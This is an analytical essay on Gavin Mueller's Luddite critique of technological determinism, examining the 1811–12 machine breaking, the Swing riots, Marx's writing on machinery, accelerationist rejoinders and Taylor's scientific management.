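# Gavin Mueller's critique of technological determinism and the claim that automation is inevitable

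## Mueller's argument and the Luddites' machine breaking

Gavin Mueller is a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam and, as Public Seminar notes, a member of the editorial collective of *Viewpoint Magazine*. In *Breaking Things at Work* (Verso, 2021), he argues that employers often bring in machines to reduce workers' control over their work, and that workers who resist have usually understood this purpose. His model is the Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machinery in 1811 and whose name later became an insult for anyone who dislikes technology. Loeb's review, *Specters of Ludd*, quotes Mueller's two stated aims, "to make Marxists into Luddites" and to turn critics of technology into Marxists. He has since applied the argument to AI, the subject of several talks listed on his University of Amsterdam profile.

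Mueller's book came out of a disagreement within the left. Accelerationists, the left-wing writers who want to push capitalist technology forward and take it over so that people can work less, see automation as an opportunity. Mueller told the magazine Notes from Below that his own jobs had taught him otherwise, because each new system took time to learn, failed to work as intended and disrupted methods that he and his colleagues had worked out together. He also gave an example of what he thinks managers want, which implies that a machine is political even before any worker objects to it. Workers who walk from station to station have time to talk and smoke, so the manager installs an assembly line, which keeps each of them in one place repeating one task.

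### Three claims

Mueller argues against three claims. The first, technological determinism, is that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt to it. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, he called this an ideology that suits the people who own the companies and make the decisions. The second, inevitability, is the narrower claim that people will end up using a given technology whatever anyone decides. The third, neutrality, is that a technology favours nobody in itself, so only its owner or its use matters. Mueller rejected this in *Lessons from the Luddites*, a radio interview with On the Media, where he doubted that putting Bernie Sanders in charge of the machines instead of Bill Gates would be enough, since "these technologies have a politics already".

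The division into three claims is not Mueller's, and he tends to slide from one to the next, but none of them entails another. A determinist about the general direction of invention can admit that a particular machine will fail or arrive fifty years late. Someone who thinks owners choose which machines to build may still conclude that owners always get their way, which is inevitability without determinism. Neutrality is independent of both, since one can regard a loom as a mere tool and think a town can refuse it, or regard it as the employer's weapon and think resistance hopeless.

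If workers keep a machine out, that counts against the claim that automation is inevitable, but not against the claim that technology is neutral. Evidence against neutrality comes from machines whose design gives managers control, including those that came to dominate their industry. The Luddites' defeat is weaker evidence that resistance is futile than people commonly assume, because it took an army and hangings to defeat them.

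### The breaking of 1811 and 1812

Workers in three trades and three regions broke machines over different grievances, but all faced a year of economic hardship. According to *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006), a history of the disturbances, the trade war with Napoleon had closed the American market to British textiles by 1811, unemployment was rising, and two poor harvests had raised food prices. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' letters and songs, doubts that machines were the main threat to these workers, though they were the threat the workers could reach.

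The machine breakers in Nottinghamshire were framework knitters. They made stockings on frames that most of them rented by the week, and merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. Piece rates were falling, and hosiers were also taking on people who had not served the legal apprenticeship. Some hosiers used extra-wide frames to knit flat cloth, which they cut up and sewed into cheap stockings known as "cut-ups". Early in 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without ruining them. The hosiers would not give way. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold broke fifty frames according to Randall, or sixty-three according to Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*. Within weeks, a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings. The deal held over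 the summer but collapsed in the autumn, when the attacks resumed under the name of Ned Ludd, a legendary apprentice said to have smashed his frame with a hammer. The Victorian Web puts the total at about a thousand machines broken by February 1812.

The conflict in Yorkshire was more plainly a fight of workers against machines. Croppers finished woollen cloth by cutting its nap with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The shearing frame mechanised this work, and Randall writes that it threatened to destroy the trade. Small masters, who could not match the big mills on cost, were reluctantly buying frames. By early April 1812 most of them had taken their frames down or seen Luddites smash them. But at Rawfolds, one of the big mills, the owner, William Cartwright, had fortified the building and housed soldiers in it. On 12 April he and the soldiers drove off a large assault, fatally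 wounding two attackers. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, machine breakers targeted steam-powered looms, and their attacks overlapped with food riots and radical politics. Crowds attacked mills in daylight. After two days of fighting at Middleton, the owners announced that they would stop running their looms. On 24 April, rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton with about 170 steam looms inside.

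Loeb, summarising the book, writes that the Luddites turned to hammers only after Parliament had ignored their appeals. The order of events actually varied by trade. Yorkshire's croppers had campaigned for the old laws that regulated their industry, until Parliament repealed them in 1809. The weavers had seen Parliament reject a minimum-wage bill in 1808, according to The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* The knitters had petitioned without success in 1778, and riots followed. But their largest campaign came after most of the frame breaking, in the spring of 1812, when they collected more than 10,000 signatures within days. The House of Lords rejected the resulting bill that July.

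The attackers usually chose their targets with some care. At Bulwell in November 1811 they fought their way into a hosier's house under gunfire, smashed every wide frame and left the standard frames alone, though they also broke his furniture in revenge. At Honley in Yorkshire they destroyed a master's new shearing frame, which he had already dismantled out of fear, and spared his other shears. A Nottingham magistrate, Robert Baker, told the government in February 1812 that resentment of hosiers who underpaid had been the main feature throughout, but conceded that he could trace no motive for some attacks. One reward poster in the National Archives collection concerns five frames broken at Lenton, even though all of them were working at full price and the men who worked them signed a statement that they had no complaint against their master.

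The government responded with a bill to make frame breaking punishable by death, replacing the existing maximum of fourteen years' transportation. It became law by early March 1812. The law failed as a tool of prosecution, partly because informers refused to send a neighbour to the gallows, though Randall thinks that the threat, together with more troops, changed the mood in the Midlands. Large numbers of soldiers then arrived in all three regions. Mueller told On the Media that there were more of them than Britain had fighting Napoleon on the continent. Randall makes the more modest claim that historians compare the force with the army Wellington had taken to the Iberian Peninsula, and he cites one estimate, which includes local militia, of perhaps 35,000 men. Mass hangings followed in January 1813. Binfield gives other reasons why the movement faded, including the end of the trade restrictions,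 some easing of food prices, and some concessions on wages and the use of machines.

### An old machine on new terms

In *Decelerate Now*, an extract adapted from the book, Mueller (2020) calls the wrecked gig mills and stocking frames "new inventions". This is a mistake for the stocking frame. Charles II, who reigned from 1660 to 1685, granted the Framework Knitters' Company a charter that regulated what its members made on their frames, so the machine was at least 125 years old when the Luddites began breaking it. London knitters had smashed a hosier's frames in 1710 because he employed too many apprentices. The gig mill, which raised the nap of woollen cloth for shearing, was older still, and English law had prohibited it since the reign of Edward VI in the mid-sixteenth century.

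The wide frame is a harder case, and people at the time disagreed about it. The *Nottingham Journal* described the targets as frames "of a new construction", while the *Nottingham Review* insisted that the breakers objected only to the shoddy goods made on the frames, not to their construction. Randall's evidence supports the *Review*. Wide frames had long been used to make pantaloons and other articles without dispute, and trouble came when hosiers used them to make stockings. By late November 1811, Luddites were also breaking frames that worked at reduced prices. They chose which frames to break mostly by the terms on which the frames were worked.

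This correction supports Mueller's case against determinism. Nottinghamshire hosiers in a falling market decided to make a cheaper product with cheaper labour, on equipment that knitters had used for generations, so no new invention forced the change. But the same facts are a problem for his argument that technology is not neutral. If knitters accepted a frame when they were paid the full price for work on it and smashed it when the price was cut, they were objecting to its use and their pay, which is very nearly what a defender of neutrality would say. Yorkshire is better evidence for Mueller's argument, because the shearing frame reduced the skill needed to finish cloth, whoever owned it.

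### What Mueller takes from the Luddites

Mueller argues that machine breaking is a practical form of criticism, in which people show what they object to by what they break. He insists that the Luddites were revolting against the industrial society behind the machines, and Current Affairs' *The Luddites Were Right* quotes his line that saying they fought machines "makes about as much sense as saying a boxer fights against fists".

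His other lesson concerns class composition, the way workers become an organised group through shared conditions and struggles. Mueller thinks a class forms through conflict, rather than already existing as a set of people with similar incomes waiting for a leader. He told Notes from Below that the Luddites organised themselves through machine breaking. They developed codes, wrote letters, petitioned the government and built a discipline that involved whole communities. Loeb quotes the book's phrase for this, "practices of political composition".

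There is good evidence for the solidarity. Randall describes a wall of silence in all three regions, which broke only when the authorities turned to ferocious methods. Neither of the men who died after Rawfolds worked in the woollen trade, and the dead at Middleton included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. It is less clear whether machine breaking created that solidarity. The croppers already had one of the strongest craft unions outside London, and the cotton weavers had run a petition and a strike across their region in 1808, so organisation seems to have made the breaking possible at least as much as the breaking produced organisation. The solidarity also had limits, since part of the knitters' complaint was that hosiers gave work to women and untrained hands, and they broke some frames that women worked.

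Historians have argued over these points for decades. E. P. Thompson saw Luddism as a turning point in the growth of class feeling, while Craig Calhoun saw it as backward-looking resistance to change. Mueller does not settle the matter. *Fully Decelerated Carbon-Neutral Luddism* (Muldoon, 2021), a mostly sympathetic review, observes that the book offers no new evidence for a radical reassessment of the movement. The book contributes an interpretation based on other people's archival research.

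From this history Mueller builds a definition of Luddism meant to apply well beyond 1811. Luddites in this sense put workers' autonomy first, including their freedom to set standards and improve conditions. They treat technology as a site of struggle and focus on the labour process, meaning how work is organised and who decides the method, pace and tools. They reject production for its own sake and distrust efficiency as a goal. Their politics spreads through collective action rather than private moral stances. They also oppose capitalist social relations and do not expect state reforms or better planning to end them.

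Mueller also counts as Luddites some people who broke no machines, such as programmers who wrote free software to keep control of their craft and farmers who installed pirated software so that they could repair their own John Deere tractors. He even finds something Luddite in shoppers who swapped tips online for cheating self-checkout machines. This last case strains the definition, since it is hard to see how the cheating gives anyone more control over their work, although Mueller suggests that enough of it might bring the cashiers back. Muldoon makes the related complaint that the word "technology" is ambiguous in the book, where it covers computers, factory equipment and whole regimes of workplace discipline. He thinks the real target is systems for managing labour. Even if Mueller is right about such systems, his argument does not provide a test for telling a harmful machine from a useful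 one.

Mueller attaches to the definition a politics of decelerationism, which means slowing technological change so that workers can organise. He distinguishes this from the "slow living" of the comfortable because his reason is tactical. He argues that employers reorganise work so often that workers scarcely have time to adjust before the next change, and that a slower pace would give them a chance to build organisations that can fight. He believes the public is already sympathetic, citing a Pew poll in which 85 percent of Americans favoured restricting automation to the most dangerous kinds of work. He also accepts piecemeal measures as part of the programme, such as the robot tax that Jeremy Corbyn proposed in Britain and South Korea's cut in tax incentives for robotics. Loeb sees a problem with timing, since resistance in Mueller's cases is strongest when a machine is new and people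 still have the older skills, and gets much harder once everyone depends on the machine.

### The Swing riots as a test

Mueller's argument assumes that opposition to technology can work. He told Notes from Below that people have fought technologies and won, and he was delighted by his interviewer's story of university cleaners in Britain who refused to use a thumb scanner until their employer removed it. He told On the Media that machine breakers in France kept factories closed for another twenty years, though he named no town or trade. The Luddites themselves won higher prices in Nottingham for a few months and got a weaving mill at Middleton shut down. According to Loeb's summary, the book presents England's Swing riots of 1830 as more effective than the Luddites in attacking machinery.

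These riots, named after an imaginary leader, Captain Swing, were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Farm labourers had depended on threshing, which separates grain from husk, for up to half their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine let one worker do the work of five. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked 514 of the machines.

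Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, asked whether the machines had caused the unrest. They searched sixty regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added the machines listed in official farming surveys, and matched the results to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes where they found no machine and 26.1 percent where machines had spread.

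That gap does not prove that threshers caused riots, because farmers who feared trouble may have held off buying them, and the parishes may have differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth used soil, which affected whether farmers bought a thresher but should have had no other bearing on riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was hard to grow on heavy British clay, so parishes that were all clay had about half as many machines as parishes with none. The share of clay had no relation to unrest before 1830, which supports using soil in this way. Using only the differences in machinery that soil accounts for, they estimate that one extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots in 1830–1832, compared with fewer than 0.4 when soil is not used.

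The direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had ever had one advertised, so each machine in the data probably represents several in use. Machines were also not the only factor. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, and it was stronger where enclosure had taken away the common land. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, in that someone will always throw a match and the question is why the forest was dry.

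The study gives good evidence that labour-saving machines provoked revolt, but it does not show that the revolt succeeded. Caprettini and Voth count riots up to 1832 and do not follow the machines afterwards, so we don't know whether farmers who lost threshers bought new ones. The army put the rising down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The abstract of a working-paper version, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the adoption of technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published abstract omits this finding, and the published article does not test it. If it is right, the labourers of 1830 slowed mechanisation for decades. That would be enough for a decelerationist, who wants only delay, but it would not contradict the view that profitable machines arrive sooner or later.

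## Marx on machinery and the question of reusing it

Some on the left have long argued that profitable machines will be introduced sooner or later, and they usually cite Karl Marx. Mueller wants to win Marxists over to Luddism, so he has to answer this argument. If Marx taught that machines determine the course of history, workers who smash them are only delaying their own liberation. Some passages in Marx support this reading, and others contradict it.

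### The determinist Marx

The most famous determinist passage is a line in Marx's *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), a polemic against the French socialist Proudhon. Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist.

Marx puts the idea more carefully in his 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. People work within relations of production, which determine who owns the workplace and who works for whom. These relations suit a given stage of the productive forces, roughly a society's tools, machines and technical knowledge. When the forces outgrow the relations, the relations become "fetters" and a period of revolution begins. Marx adds that no social order falls before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. A socialist who accepts this has a reason to welcome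 every new machine, since each one brings the end of capitalism closer.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave this reading its most careful defence in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argues that productive forces tend to grow because people face scarcity, are clever enough to find better ways of producing, and are rational enough to adopt them. Relations of production last while they help this growth and give way when they hold it back. Cohen accepts that capitalism also affects technology, but he holds that capitalism exists at a given stage because it suits the growth of the productive forces at that stage.

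A Luddite victory doesn't refute this long-run determinism. To argue against it, Mueller has to deny that productive forces can develop in only one direction. If owners choose between machines partly to keep workers obedient, then the direction of development depends on who already has power.

### Machines as weapons

The best support for that reply is the long chapter on machinery in the first volume of *Capital*. Marx said there that one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 whose sole purpose was to give capital "weapons against the revolts of the working-class". He put the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, first. Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, had praised it as a creation "destined to restore order among the industrious classes". Marx also cites James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who told an official commission that he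 introduced self-acting tools because of the engineers' strikes of 1851. The tools let him cut his workforce of adult men from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably.

This is good evidence of motive because it comes from an employer and an admirer of employers, but it doesn't establish a "sole purpose". Halving the wage bill would have attracted Nasmyth even if his men had never gone on strike, and in cases like his it is hard to separate the wish for control from the wish for lower costs.

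Defenders of neutrality like to quote other passages from the same chapter. Marx says that workers needed time and experience to learn to distinguish machinery from its use by capital, and to attack that use. (He blames the Luddite movement chiefly on the power loom, which fits only Lancashire and Cheshire.) He accepts that machinery "considered alone" shortens working hours, but says that it lengthens them in the service of capital. He then mocks economists who treat any critic of the capitalist use of machines as an enemy of machines. He compares them to Dickens's murderer Bill Sikes, whom he imagines telling the jury that the knife was to blame and that surgeons need knives too. The joke works only if a machine, like a knife, is harmless in itself and good or bad depending on who holds it.

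Yet Marx also says that in the factory the machine makes use of the worker, and that this reversal has a "technical and palpable reality". If the reversal is technical, a new owner would not remove it. Marx comes closest to reconciling the two ideas when he compares two descriptions of the factory in Ure's book, one of workers tending a system of machines and the other of workers as organs of a vast automaton. He says the first fits any large-scale use of machinery and the second fits its use by capital. He evidently believed that workers could turn the second kind of factory into the first, but he didn't say how much of the equipment they would have to rebuild.

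### The text the accelerationists prefer

Accelerationists draw instead on a few pages that Marx never published. He wrote them in February 1858 in the notebooks called the *Grundrisse*, and they are usually known as *The Fragment on Machines*, a title taken from a 1964 Italian translation. Marx imagines an automatic system of machinery that the worker merely tends as "watchman and regulator". Output then depends less on hours worked than on science and on the "general intellect", a phrase he uses once, in English. He sees a contradiction in the way capital keeps reducing the labour needed to make things while treating labour time as the only measure of wealth. He expects production for exchange to break down, after which workers would take over their own surplus labour and society would measure its wealth in free time.

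The *Fragment* also has an explicit argument for reusing machinery, which is why it appeals so strongly to people who want to take over Amazon. Marx grants that machinery is the form of equipment best suited to capital, but he says it does not follow that capitalism is the best social arrangement for using machinery. He compares machinery to gold, which would still be useful if it stopped being money.

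The Italian philosopher Antonio Negri called the *Grundrisse* the summit of Marx's revolutionary thought, and the British writers Paul Mason and Aaron Bastani have built on the *Fragment* more recently. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, thinks they chose the wrong text. He notes that the *Fragment* mentions no particular factory, industry or country, and that the crisis it describes comes from the logic of the system, without anyone organising. The chapter in *Capital* covers particular factories, industries and countries, as well as organising, laws, wars and divisions among the workers. Spence concludes that the *Fragment* was a private thought experiment that failed, and that Marx never developed it.

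That is mostly persuasive, but the *Fragment* is less one-sided than either its admirers or Spence suggest. In it, Marx says that machines come mostly from the division of labour and only secondarily from science. In his account, employers split up a job until each worker's task is so mechanical that a machine can do it. Marx adds "hence the workers' struggle against machinery", and Mueller could cite this passage to support his own argument.

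### Competition and the return of inevitability

Marx uses relative surplus value to explain why employers mechanise. This is the extra unpaid labour time they gain when rising productivity shortens the time needed to produce the workers' wages. Suppose people work eight hours a day, and the food, clothes and housing that a day's wage buys take four hours to produce. In Marx's terms, each worker spends four hours producing the equivalent of the wage and four working unpaid. If new machinery lets farms, mills and builders supply the same goods with a quarter less labour, the wage takes three hours to produce and unpaid time rises to five, although nobody works longer or consumes less. If workers then won a wage that bought a third more goods, paid time would return to four hours and the employers' gain would disappear.

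Only cheaper necessities have this effect. A machine that makes yachts more cheaply doesn't change the cost of feeding a worker. But an individual employer isn't usually thinking about the general cost of living, so there must be another motive for buying the machine. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx explains it by competition, using an example in shillings and pence, with twelve pence to the shilling. The first two rows below are his, for one worker's twelve-hour day. The other two apply his figures to a rival who falls behind and to a trade in which everyone has caught up.

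| Situation | Articles | Price each | Sales | Materials and equipment | Wage | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All owners use the old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| One owner doubles output and undercuts the rest | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| A rival keeps the old method but must match the price | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | loss of 1s |
| All owners use the new method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

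The first owner triples the daily surplus, and the rival has to copy the method or go out of business. Once everyone has copied it, the extra gain disappears and each owner's surplus returns to one shilling. Marx calls this a "coercive law of competition". The argument has force even without his theory that labour is the source of value, since any firm with lower costs can undercut the others.

This is a form of inevitability without technological determinism. The pressure to adopt a machine comes from the market, and it would exist even if the machine were badly designed and everyone who used it hated it. This argument is harder for Mueller to answer than the claim that progress can't be stopped, because workers who keep a machine out of their own firm may bankrupt it. People now make the same argument about rival AI developers. The example of the cleaners who refused a thumb scanner doesn't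 answer it, because a university doesn't lose students to its rivals by going without a scanner.

Marx's own chapter contains a better reply. The ribbon loom, which let an inexperienced boy weave many ribbons at once by moving a rod, set off revolts across much of Europe in the seventeenth century. After riots by ribbon weavers, the town council of Leiden prohibited it. The Dutch government passed further restrictions in the 1630s and allowed the loom, under conditions, only in 1661. An imperial edict banned it throughout Germany in 1685, Emperor Charles VI renewed the ban in 1719, and the Hamburg senate had a loom burnt in public. Saxony did not openly permit it until 1765, eighty years after the imperial edict, though the word "openly" suggests that some masters were already using it in secret. These bans could work where a single workshop's refusal would have failed, because they bound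 every competitor in the territory. They delayed the loom's open use for decades but did not prevent its eventual adoption.

So competition makes adoption likely only if the machine lowers costs at current wages and taxes and rivals are free to use it. Laws and industry-wide agreements can change both conditions. This poses a different problem for Mueller, because the bodies that can bind a whole industry are governments and large unions. He accepts a robot tax, but he told Notes from Below that he finds it hard to be enthusiastic about the official labour movement, and he prefers to start from what people do on the shop floor. Resistance there can even backfire. Ure warned workers that their strikes hastened the adoption of machines. Marx pointed out that Ure said the opposite elsewhere, but Nasmyth's testimony fits the warning.

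### Panzieri, Kautsky and the charge of trusting machines

Mueller concedes that there is "evidence for a technophilic Marx" (quoted in Loeb), but he denies that Marx was a determinist. He also reverses Marx's verdict on the Luddites, because he thinks their fight against the machines was already a fight against the society behind the machines. This interpretation is attractive, but it is Mueller's own, and the text of *Capital* contradicts it.

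Mueller owes much of this to Raniero Panzieri, an Italian Marxist whom he named to Notes from Below as an influence, along with the Frankfurt School. Panzieri studied the big factories of Turin around 1960. Viewpoint Magazine's *Krahl Panzieri and technological capitalism* (2018) says he combined "co-research", or direct contact and dialogue with the workers, with a return to Marx's writing on machines. He opposed "objectivists", people on the left who saw technical progress as rational in itself and capitalism as a distortion of it. Panzieri's essay *The capitalist use of machinery* argues that capital determines how technology develops, so there is no independent progress for capitalism to distort. In *Surplus value and planning* he finds the same oversight in Lenin, who knew what machines did to workers but missed how far the employer's power to plan the factory rested on its control of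 science. Muldoon notes that Panzieri also criticised trade unions for fighting over wages while letting new technology into the plant. In the eight-hour example, such a union contests how the day's product is divided but lets the employer decide how people spend the day.

Negri came out of the same Italian movement but took the opposite view. In *The Appropriation of Fixed Capital*, he takes up the hypothesis that people who work with digital machines absorb the machines' powers and are transformed. Muldoon therefore describes Mueller's book as a bet on Panzieri over Negri, although the book mostly keeps the Italian debates in the background.

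Drawing on Panzieri's argument, Mueller accuses a long line of Marxists of trusting capitalist technology. Pirani (2021), in *Luddism for age of robotics*, quotes his description of theorists who saw it as a means to "both abundance and leisure" once the masses had taken power. Mueller mainly blames Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the Second International, the federation of socialist parties founded in 1889. He told Notes from Below that these parties thought socialism was inevitable, that this belief distorted their view of technology, and that it ended in fascism. The last claim is far too quick, because fascism had many causes and Mueller gives no evidence that a theory of machines was among the important ones.

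Muldoon, who has studied the German workers' movement, thinks the portrait of Kautsky is a caricature. Kautsky wanted workers to have "a wide measure of self-government" in industry, and warned that a communist economy without it could become a basis for despotism. Nationalisation alone would not satisfy him, since it only replaced private owners with state officials. Rosa Luxemburg, another leading figure in the movement, wanted factories reorganised on new principles, with short hours, healthy workrooms and a variety of work.

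This evidence shows that they did not want obedient workers in state-owned factories. It is a weaker answer to Panzieri's charge, because nearly all of it concerns who manages the factory and how many hours people work. Workers could elect the managers of a cotton mill without ever asking whether the spinning machines should be different. Luxemburg comes closest to raising that question when she demands variety.

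Kautsky also raised a problem that Mueller needs to address. If workers in a powerful industry had sole control of it, they might cut output and raise prices "without troubling about the community". A trade that keeps out a machine could do the same. Croppers had good reasons to defend hand shearing, but people who needed cheap cloth also had an interest, and the principle of workers' autonomy does not settle how to weigh the two.

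Martin (2021), reviewing the book for the *Journal of Resistance Studies*, asks what a Marxist analysis would add to the understanding of movements against nuclear power, nuclear weapons and fossil fuels. The movement against nuclear power has been very successful, with few workers from the industry and no sabotage. Many Western Marxists at first supported nuclear power, and protest against it was extremely difficult in the socialist states. Marx's analysis does help in the workplace, because it explains why even a reluctant employer buys the machine. It is much less clear what the concept of relative surplus value offers opponents of nuclear weapons, since governments don't buy those weapons to lower the price of goods that workers need.

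### Can machines built for profit serve other ends?

The practical dispute is over what to do with existing machines. In *Emergency Breaks*, a review in Real Life, the historian Erik Baker writes that Mueller regards a socialist Amazon as a contradiction in terms, because the firm's technical innovations are inseparable from its exploitation of workers. The most serious opponents of this view are Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, the accelerationists who wrote *Inventing the Future*, though they also reject the idea that technology is neutral. Muldoon quotes them as calling any technology "political but flexible". They argue that a system that centralises decisions about infrastructure makes private control easier but also gives the public a single point at which to decide collectively. They reject Taylorism outright because they see it as built to exploit. Both sides would therefore keep some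 technologies and discard others, but they disagree about how many to keep.

Muldoon complains that Mueller never defines "technology", which matters for the question of reuse. Mueller sometimes writes that technology as such robs people of control over their lives, which makes reuse look hopeless, but he also praises hackers who refit devices for their own purposes, which makes it plainly possible. Martin's distinction between artefacts and technologies would help. An artefact is the physical object, while a technology is the object together with the routines and social relations around it. Artefacts aren't neutral, because each is easier to use for some purposes than for others, but this is a matter of degree and one can examine it case by case.

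Two Amazon technologies illustrate how such an examination might go. Software that finds the quickest route for a parcel would be useful under any owner, but a wristband that tracks a warehouse worker's movements would be of little use if nobody wanted to speed the worker up. The self-acting mule falls between the two. A cooperative could use it to spin cotton at a gentler pace, but its members would still be minding a machine instead of practising a craft.

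How much that last point matters depends on what one wants from work. Accelerationists care about how many hours a machine saves, while Mueller cares about who is in control during the hours that remain. Marx is closer to the accelerationists in the *Fragment*, where he says that labour "cannot become play" and places freedom largely in the time outside it. Baker is sympathetic to Mueller but doubts that anyone could win much more free time without much of the technology that capitalism has produced. Mirzai, in a student review from Goldsmiths, makes a point in Mueller's favour that holds despite these objections. Owners are already deciding what to develop next, so we do not face an open choice between capitalist and socialist automation. Even if every existing machine were reusable, workers would have a reason to fight over the new ones now.

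Mueller's own example of a better technology is free software, code that anyone may read, change and share. He told Notes from Below that the programmers who wrote it, whom he counts as Luddites, were in some ways more successful than the originals. He argues that without them, Microsoft and Apple might each have had their own programming language, and anyone trained in one would have been stuck with that employer. Because programmers share languages, they can change employers and take their skills with them.

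The example is a good one, but it supports Srnicek and Williams at least as much as Mueller. The hackers repurposed the computers that industry had produced, replacing the programs and the terms of ownership. Flexibility also helps companies as well as programmers, since a shared language makes it easier for a programmer to quit and for a company to find a replacement. Mueller himself mentions that Microsoft, the hackers' old enemy, now owns GitHub, the largest store of open-source code.

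The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) rejects the comparison between programmers and Luddites in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*. He says that programmers resemble the mechanics who built the power looms, since they have spent decades automating typing pools, travel agencies and record stores. In his view, each contribution to an open-source project adds to that automation. He recalls that the mechanics were displaced in turn, when employers found that boys and labourers could work the improved tools. The engineers' dispute of 1852 ended after four months, when the money ran out, and *The Times* dismissed their complaint as a cry against "inevitable and irresistible laws". But strikes by these same engineers had led Nasmyth to introduce his self-acting tools, so at least one employer had deliberately chosen the kind of change that *The Times* called inevitable.

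Goedecke later added that some software does work no human could do, and that engineers who have not profited from automation are blameless. His objection is still about hypocrisy, which doesn't make someone wrong about what a machine is for. It is a stronger objection to Mueller's hope that struggles over technology will unite workers, because a former travel agent has little reason to support the people who wrote the booking site. But software engineers can refuse to build the technology, an option weavers did not have with looms. Mueller told Notes from Below that tech workers are well placed to act because they know how their companies' systems run, and he counts their refusals to work on particular projects as part of the same politics.

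## Scientific management and the loss of skill

Like tech workers today, factory workers once knew more than their managers about how the work was done. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who had worked as a machinist and a foreman, thought this was the main obstacle to running a factory well. A manager who didn't know how long a job should take had to accept whatever pace the workers set.

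### Taylor's procedure

Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, starts by admitting how little managers know. A plant with 500 to 1,000 workers might contain twenty or thirty trades, each with fifty or a hundred ways of doing any one part of the work, and almost nobody had written them down. His remedy was to have observers time each movement of good workers with a stopwatch. Managers then divided the job into its elements, worked out a standard method for each, and chose and trained people to follow it. A planning office told each worker in writing, at least a day ahead, what to do, how to do it and how long it should take. Anyone who finished correctly and on time earned 30 to 100 percent above the ordinary wage. Employers already used piece rates and bonuses, and Taylor considered the pay system a minor element, but the planning was new.

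Taylor's best-known example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where about 75 men loaded iron bars called pigs, weighing 92 pounds each, onto railway cars. The company had 80,000 tons to move. Each man loaded about 12.5 long tons a day (a long ton is 2,240 pounds), and Taylor concluded that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. He picked a thrifty labourer, whom he called Schmidt, and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15 if he would do exactly as he was told. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, walk and rest, and by half past five he had loaded 47.5 tons. The last three rows below follow from Taylor's figures.

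| | Old method | Taylor's method |
|---|---|---|
| Tons per man per day | 12.5 | 47.5 |
| Daily pay | $1.15 | $1.85 |
| Labour cost per ton | 9.2 cents | 3.9 cents |
| Days of work to load 80,000 tons | 6,400 | about 1,680 |
| Wages for 80,000 tons | $7,360 | about $3,120 |

Output per man rose by 280 percent and pay by 61 percent, so the labour cost of a ton fell by 58 percent. At the old rate per ton, Schmidt would have earned $4.37 a day. The table somewhat overstates the saving because it leaves out the wages of the man who timed the work and the cost of the experiments.

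Taylor attributed the result to a law of fatigue that his colleague Carl Barth had found by plotting the experimental records as curves. A man handling 92-pound pigs could be under load for only 43 percent of the day, but with half-pigs the figure rose to 58 percent. Taylor wrote that Schmidt, left to himself, would have worn himself out before noon. By Taylor's account, only about one man in eight in the gang could keep up the new pace, or about nine of the original 75.

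Many readers doubted the tonnage Taylor reported, and he answered them in a footnote. He multiplied out the number of pigs, the walking speed and the distance to the car, but this shows only that his numbers are consistent with each other. Nelson (1995), in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*, calls the Schmidt story "largely apocryphal", citing a 1974 study by Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni. They traced the target to a much cruder test, in which ten picked men loaded a car as fast as they could and Taylor's assistants then made a large deduction for rest. Schmidt was a real man, identified as Henry Noll in the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Scientific Management*, which describes Taylor's account as partly fabricated. The example is therefore poor evidence of what Taylor's science could achieve, though it is good evidence of what he wanted managers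 to do.

### Who sets the pace

Mueller thinks the science in scientific management was mostly a pretense. In a passage from his book that Computer Weekly quotes, he says owners often had only a vague idea of how their products were made, which let workers slow or stop production. He sees Taylor's system as mainly a way of "shattering this tremendous source of worker power".

Taylor's memories of the Midvale Steel Company, where he started work in 1878, support this reading better than the pig iron does. He wrote that "the shop was really run by the workmen, and not by the bosses". The machinists had agreed on a pace for every lathe, at about a third of what he considered a good day's work, and they drove out newcomers who exceeded it. When Taylor became a gang boss, he sacked men, cut piece rates and trained replacements. In response, the machinists broke their machines and blamed him for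 overstraining the equipment, until he made the men pay towards repairs. After about three years, many of the machines were producing twice as much. But he told friends in the shop that in their place he would have resisted too, because they would have had to work harder for the same money.

Taylor understood that workers' knowledge gave them control over the pace of work. But he wanted that control in order to raise output, so Mueller draws too sharp a contrast between finding better methods and breaking workers' power. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) summarises a similar point made by two later theorists of the workplace, Andrew Friedman and Richard Edwards. An employer buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work, and has to supervise the worker to turn that time into work. The pursuit of profit therefore gives employers a reason to seek control even if they have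 no desire to dominate workers.

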